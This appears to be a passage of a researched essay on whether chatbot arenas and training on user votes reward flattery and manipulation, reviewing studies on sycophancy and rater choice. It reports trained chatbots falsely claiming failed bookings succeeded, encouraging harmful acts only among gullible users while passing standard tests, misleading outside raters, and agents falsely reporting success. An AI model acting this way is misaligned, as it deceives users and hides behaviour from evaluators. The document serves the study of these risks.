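Developers use the votes. Meta's chief executive admitted that his team had tuned a model for the arena, and private tests let any company choose among finished versions by score. It is less clear how many companies train directly on arena votes. The argument doesn't depend on such training, because a flattering version can win a private test even if nobody trained it to flatter.

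### Whether pleasing replies win votes

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Some talked with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to affirm what they had done about as often as leading commercial models do. The others talked with one that was less ready to take their side. People who talked with the affirming chatbot came away more convinced that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point.

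In a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants rated an affirming chatbot's replies 0.46 points, or 9%, better than a non-affirming chatbot's. They were in much the same position as an arena's voting user, since they judged replies about their own problem. But each participant used only one chatbot, and seeing a second reply might have changed their ratings.

In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and each read one reply. How right they felt did not differ significantly between warm, human-like replies and neutral, machine-like ones. A neutral reply can agree with everything a person says, so an arena that corrected for cheerful tone could still reward replies that tell people they were right.

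Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether Chatbot Arena voters prefer replies that agree with them. They sampled up to 50,000 conversations and kept the 12,759 in which the user had made at least one claim. A language model then rated each reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. In a check on 299 examples, the model's verdicts on whether a reply had agreed inappropriately matched the researchers' majority verdict 92% of the time. The table compares the arena with Anthropic's 2022 data, in which paid workers judged their own chats, and with Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators recruited in five countries. The last two columns are in percentage points.

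| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Equal | Preferred reply agreed less | Difference | Difference on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

When one arena reply agreed with the user more than the other did, it won about 59% of the time. Much of this may be harmless, because people should prefer agreement when they are right. On valid factual claims, voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 14.2 points.

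The figure for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, 23.4 points, is more worrying. It means that the more agreeable reply won at least 62% of the battles in which the two replies differed. The researchers report groups of more than 100 comparisons, and if this one was barely that large, its margin of error would probably be over 10 points either way. The arena's voters also favoured agreement more on high-stakes claims (16.3 points) than on low-stakes ones (7.8 points).

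Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple story that people generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. That is fair for the three datasets together, but the arena's numbers are less reassuring. These are also raw counts, and the more agreeable reply may have been longer or come from a stronger model, so agreement itself may explain only part of the difference.

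More heavy-handed tactics can backfire. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), people who discussed health with chatbots that researchers had steered towards manipulation found them less knowledgeable, less helpful and less enjoyable. This suggests that users would vote against some manipulation. It is weaker evidence about training on votes, because training would drop the tactics that annoy people and keep the ones they like.

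Users seem to like agreement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Where beliefs were at risk, the chatbot was most often validating what the user already thought, and users often sought this out. Users gave conversations with this potential for harm higher approval than usual. Such conversations made up about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle, the highest share for any topic, and less than 1% of those on software development. Any reward for validation is therefore likely to be concentrated in a minority of an arena's prompts.

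In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) conclude that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive replies are to typical users. They base this on the findings of Singh and colleagues, which concern private tests and access to data, not why people vote as they do. Voters also reward things other than persuasion. In about half of the arena battles that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, the two replies agreed with the user equally, so something other than agreement decided the vote.

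### Whether training finds what pleases people

Williams and colleagues trained a small Llama model on feedback from other language models playing users. The model had already had safety training, and at the start it behaved properly in almost all of the test conversations. The training method uses single replies marked good or bad, much like ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They repeated the cycle of chatting, scoring and training until the scores stopped rising.

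In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Simulated users tended to give lower ratings to replies that mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft. The researchers gave some users a background that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. These users rewarded encouragement, and the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else ordinary advice. It could use the background information in the conversation to tell the groups apart.

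Standard tests would probably have missed this. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model for sycophancy and toxicity, and in the version with 2% gullible users the scores were no different. The harmful behaviour also appeared when the researchers trained Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model.

The researchers created the experiment's gullible users, so it shows that a model can learn to exploit a weakness in its judges, but not how many real people have that weakness. Williams and colleagues admit that one of their settings, in which users try something harmful and then enjoy it, is unrealistic. They reply that the simulations needn't describe most people, since the behaviour arose even when only 2% of users were gullible. That is a good argument that such behaviour can arise, but a developer would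 need to know how many real users reward it to estimate how often it does. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 involved real users, but OpenAI never isolated the effect of their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A reward model can also carry people's mistakes into training. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 common misconceptions and had a chatbot write 4,096 replies to each, with instructions to agree with the user. The reward model Anthropic had used for Claude 2 then chose the best reply. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen reply still supported the false belief about 75% of the time. The reward model did remove some of the sycophancy, but a perfect judge would have cut the rate to about 25%, because in most cases at least one of the 4,096 replies was truthful.

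### What a battle leaves out

Manipulation is harder in an arena battle partly because the user sees two replies. If a man wants to quit his job and one reply includes a question about how long his savings will last, he has been reminded of the issue even if the other reply only encourages him. Williams and colleagues' simulated users had no second reply to compare. But this protects users only partly. In the arena votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, users had seen both replies, and the more agreeable one still tended to win.

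Because arenas hide models' names, a model can't build up a following. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted the affirming chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, but an arena visitor can't choose to get the model that flattered him in his next battle. His vote still counts for that model, so anonymity doesn't stop a single flattering reply from earning points.

Most battles also end after one prompt, which leaves little time to wear someone down or gain their trust. *Who's in Charge?* examined groups of conversations for distorted beliefs and found that in most groups the problem grew as the conversation went on. But flattery doesn't need many turns. Williams and colleagues' models became manipulative in simulated conversations of only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten turns gave no worse results, although the researchers think this was because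 their training method became unstable.

An arena model also has no information about a voter except what he types. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how information about a user affects a model's answers by giving 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite undue agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person made little difference.

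Even without a profile, a single message can reveal which answer a user wants. The man who asks to hear that he's doing the right thing, for example, has told both models what he wants them to say. In the same test, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from those who seemed open to it.

When a man votes for a reply that encourages him to resign, he hasn't resigned yet, so the model gains nothing from what he does afterwards. This removes the incentive in Williams and colleagues' least realistic setting, where the chatbot got better scores by nudging people into acting. But his vote also can't reflect any later regret. If he runs out of money in March, his November vote still counts in favour of that reply.

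These limits make the incentive in a battle narrower than the word "manipulation" suggests. A reply has little chance of changing a stranger's mind in one message, and a much better chance of winning by confidently telling him what he already thinks. This can still do harm. Cheng and colleagues' participants became surer of themselves and less willing to apologise after a single conversation.

Arena's agent ranking has fewer of these protections because each user works with one model, often over many steps. Arena has found that some agents falsely report success. Such an agent is in much the same position as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant, except that Arena also checks for false reports.

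### How much approval is worth

The man's message can illustrate how large the incentive might be. Suppose two replies are equally well written, but one approves of his plan and the other asks about his savings and whether he has another job lined up. Suppose also that 60% of voters prefer the one that approves. If every prompt on the arena were like this, a model that always approved would win 60% of its battles against one that never did, a lead of about 70 points.

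Most prompts don't ask for approval. If a tenth of them do, and the two models are equal on everything else, the approving model wins 60% of that tenth and 50% of the rest:

0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 51%

A model that wins 51% of its battles leads by about 7 points, the same as the gap between first and second place in November 2026. A model that gives approving replies would reach that rate if 2% of voters always chose the approving reply and everyone else split evenly.

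The 60 to 40 split is invented, but the arena's votes suggest that it is plausible, since the more agreeable reply won at least 62% of the time on invalid moral and interpersonal claims. The votes also allow a rough check on the 7 points. If Bhattacharjee and colleagues' sample contained the full 50,000 conversations, about a quarter of arena conversations included a claim, and in about half of those one reply agreed more than the other. A model that always gave the more agreeable reply in these battles would win 59% of them and gain about 8 points overall. That figure includes deserved agreement and possibly some effects of length, so the gain from undue agreement alone should be smaller.

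The incentive remains even if other developers do the same. If every rival also approved, an approving model would gain no lead, but a model that asked about savings would fall 7 points behind. However many rivals approve, a developer's model scores about 7 points lower if it doesn't approve.

A seven-point difference is hard to tell from chance in a ranking, but it can still affect which version a company releases. Suppose a developer privately tests two versions that differ only in this way, collects 3,000 votes on each and keeps the higher scorer. Ignoring ties, it will keep the approving version about 78% of the time, and may never learn why that version won. With 1,000 votes each, the figure is about 67%.

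Approval can also be the right answer. The man may have a year's savings and a new job that he didn't mention, in which case the encouraging reply served him better than a list of warnings. A vote for it would then be a sign of quality. The invented case shows how approval could win votes, but we can't tell from the votes alone how often users are right to want it.

### Whether outside raters would be safer

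Williams and colleagues think that outside raters are harder to manipulate, though not immune. A model usually has no information about the rater who will score it, so it can't exploit that person's weaknesses and can only use tricks that work on raters on average. The exception is a rater who chats with the model, because the conversation reveals information about them. Williams and colleagues give Anthropic's 2022 data as an example.

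The best-known evidence on the subject comes from Sharma and colleagues, who took 15,000 comparisons from that dataset and had GPT-4 label how the two replies differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which reply people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors, although truthful replies also did better. Because the raters had been talking to the models themselves, the result is evidence about people who judge their own conversations, not about separate raters.

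In another part of the study, Sharma and colleagues showed outside crowd-workers a message from someone who believed a misconception, along with one reply that convincingly agreed with the mistake and another that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. Five people judged each pair without access to the internet. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The workers had no reason to feel flattered, so when they preferred the reply that agreed with the mistake, it was probably the convincing writing that persuaded them. Using outside raters can weaken the reward for flattery, but models can still be rewarded for sounding right. Williams and colleagues also cite a concurrent study by Wen and others in which training on outside raters' judgements led models to mislead those raters about factual questions and code.

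In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who only imagined being in a conflict rated the affirming reply 9% higher, about the same difference as among people with a real one. A company that tells its raters to put themselves in the user's place may therefore bring back some of the preference for affirming replies that it hoped to avoid.

A language model can make the same mistake when it acts as the outside judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had one write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rule for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". They trained a small Llama model with a judge that followed each rule, and compared it with one trained on the opposite rule. After training on 20 such values, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% under the opposite rules. The effect is small, and the researchers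 had picked these 20 values because they expected a problem. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

Community Alignment's annotators showed almost no preference for agreement, and slightly favoured less agreeable replies on invalid moral claims. This doesn't establish that recruited raters are preferable to voting users, because the dataset also used different prompts, offered four replies at a time and was built to study people's values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that annotators in such a setting may judge more carefully than arena visitors picking a favourite. The comparison can't separate the effect of more careful judging from the effect of who was judging whom.

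Outside raters also lack information that the user has, and this matters most on personal questions. *Substance over Style* (2025) compared users' ratings of 155 coaching conversations with ratings by a language model and by three experts who read the transcripts. Agreement was low to moderate. It was highest on fairly objective questions, such as whether the conversation had helped to set a goal, and lowest on how well the coach had drawn out the user's own motivation. The experts' ratings were closer to the users' than the language model's were.

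Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, found a related problem when outsiders judged transcripts of chatbots that recommend things to users. The outsiders' ratings of separate qualities, such as trust and rapport, largely reflected one overall impression. An outsider who thinks the reply to the man was sensible may therefore also rate it as kind, even if it made him feel stupid.

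The user's own judgement isn't a perfect standard either. In a small pilot for *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, annotators tried to predict which replies the original participants had preferred. One annotator was right about 64% of the time on other people's conversations. The same annotator had been the participant in one of the seven conversations, and matched only 60% of their own earlier choices in it. The numbers are very rough because they come from one person, who rejudged only one of their own conversations, but they suggest that some of the disagreement between askers and outsiders arises because askers would choose differently on another day.

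These studies show what outsiders miss, but they don't measure how much flattery outsiders would catch. A researcher could test this directly by showing the same two replies, one approving and one raising doubts, to the man who wants to quit and to several strangers, and asking which they prefer. The researcher would then ask the man again a few months later. If he still preferred approval after living with the result, the strangers' objections would look more like a difference of opinion than protection.

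A developer could also have an outside judge remove harmful replies before training on users' votes. Williams and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The filter often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then steered people away from booking at all, which the judge was less likely to flag. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training was less effective, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total. It improved the models' scores on standard safety tests but left much of the harmful behaviour in place.
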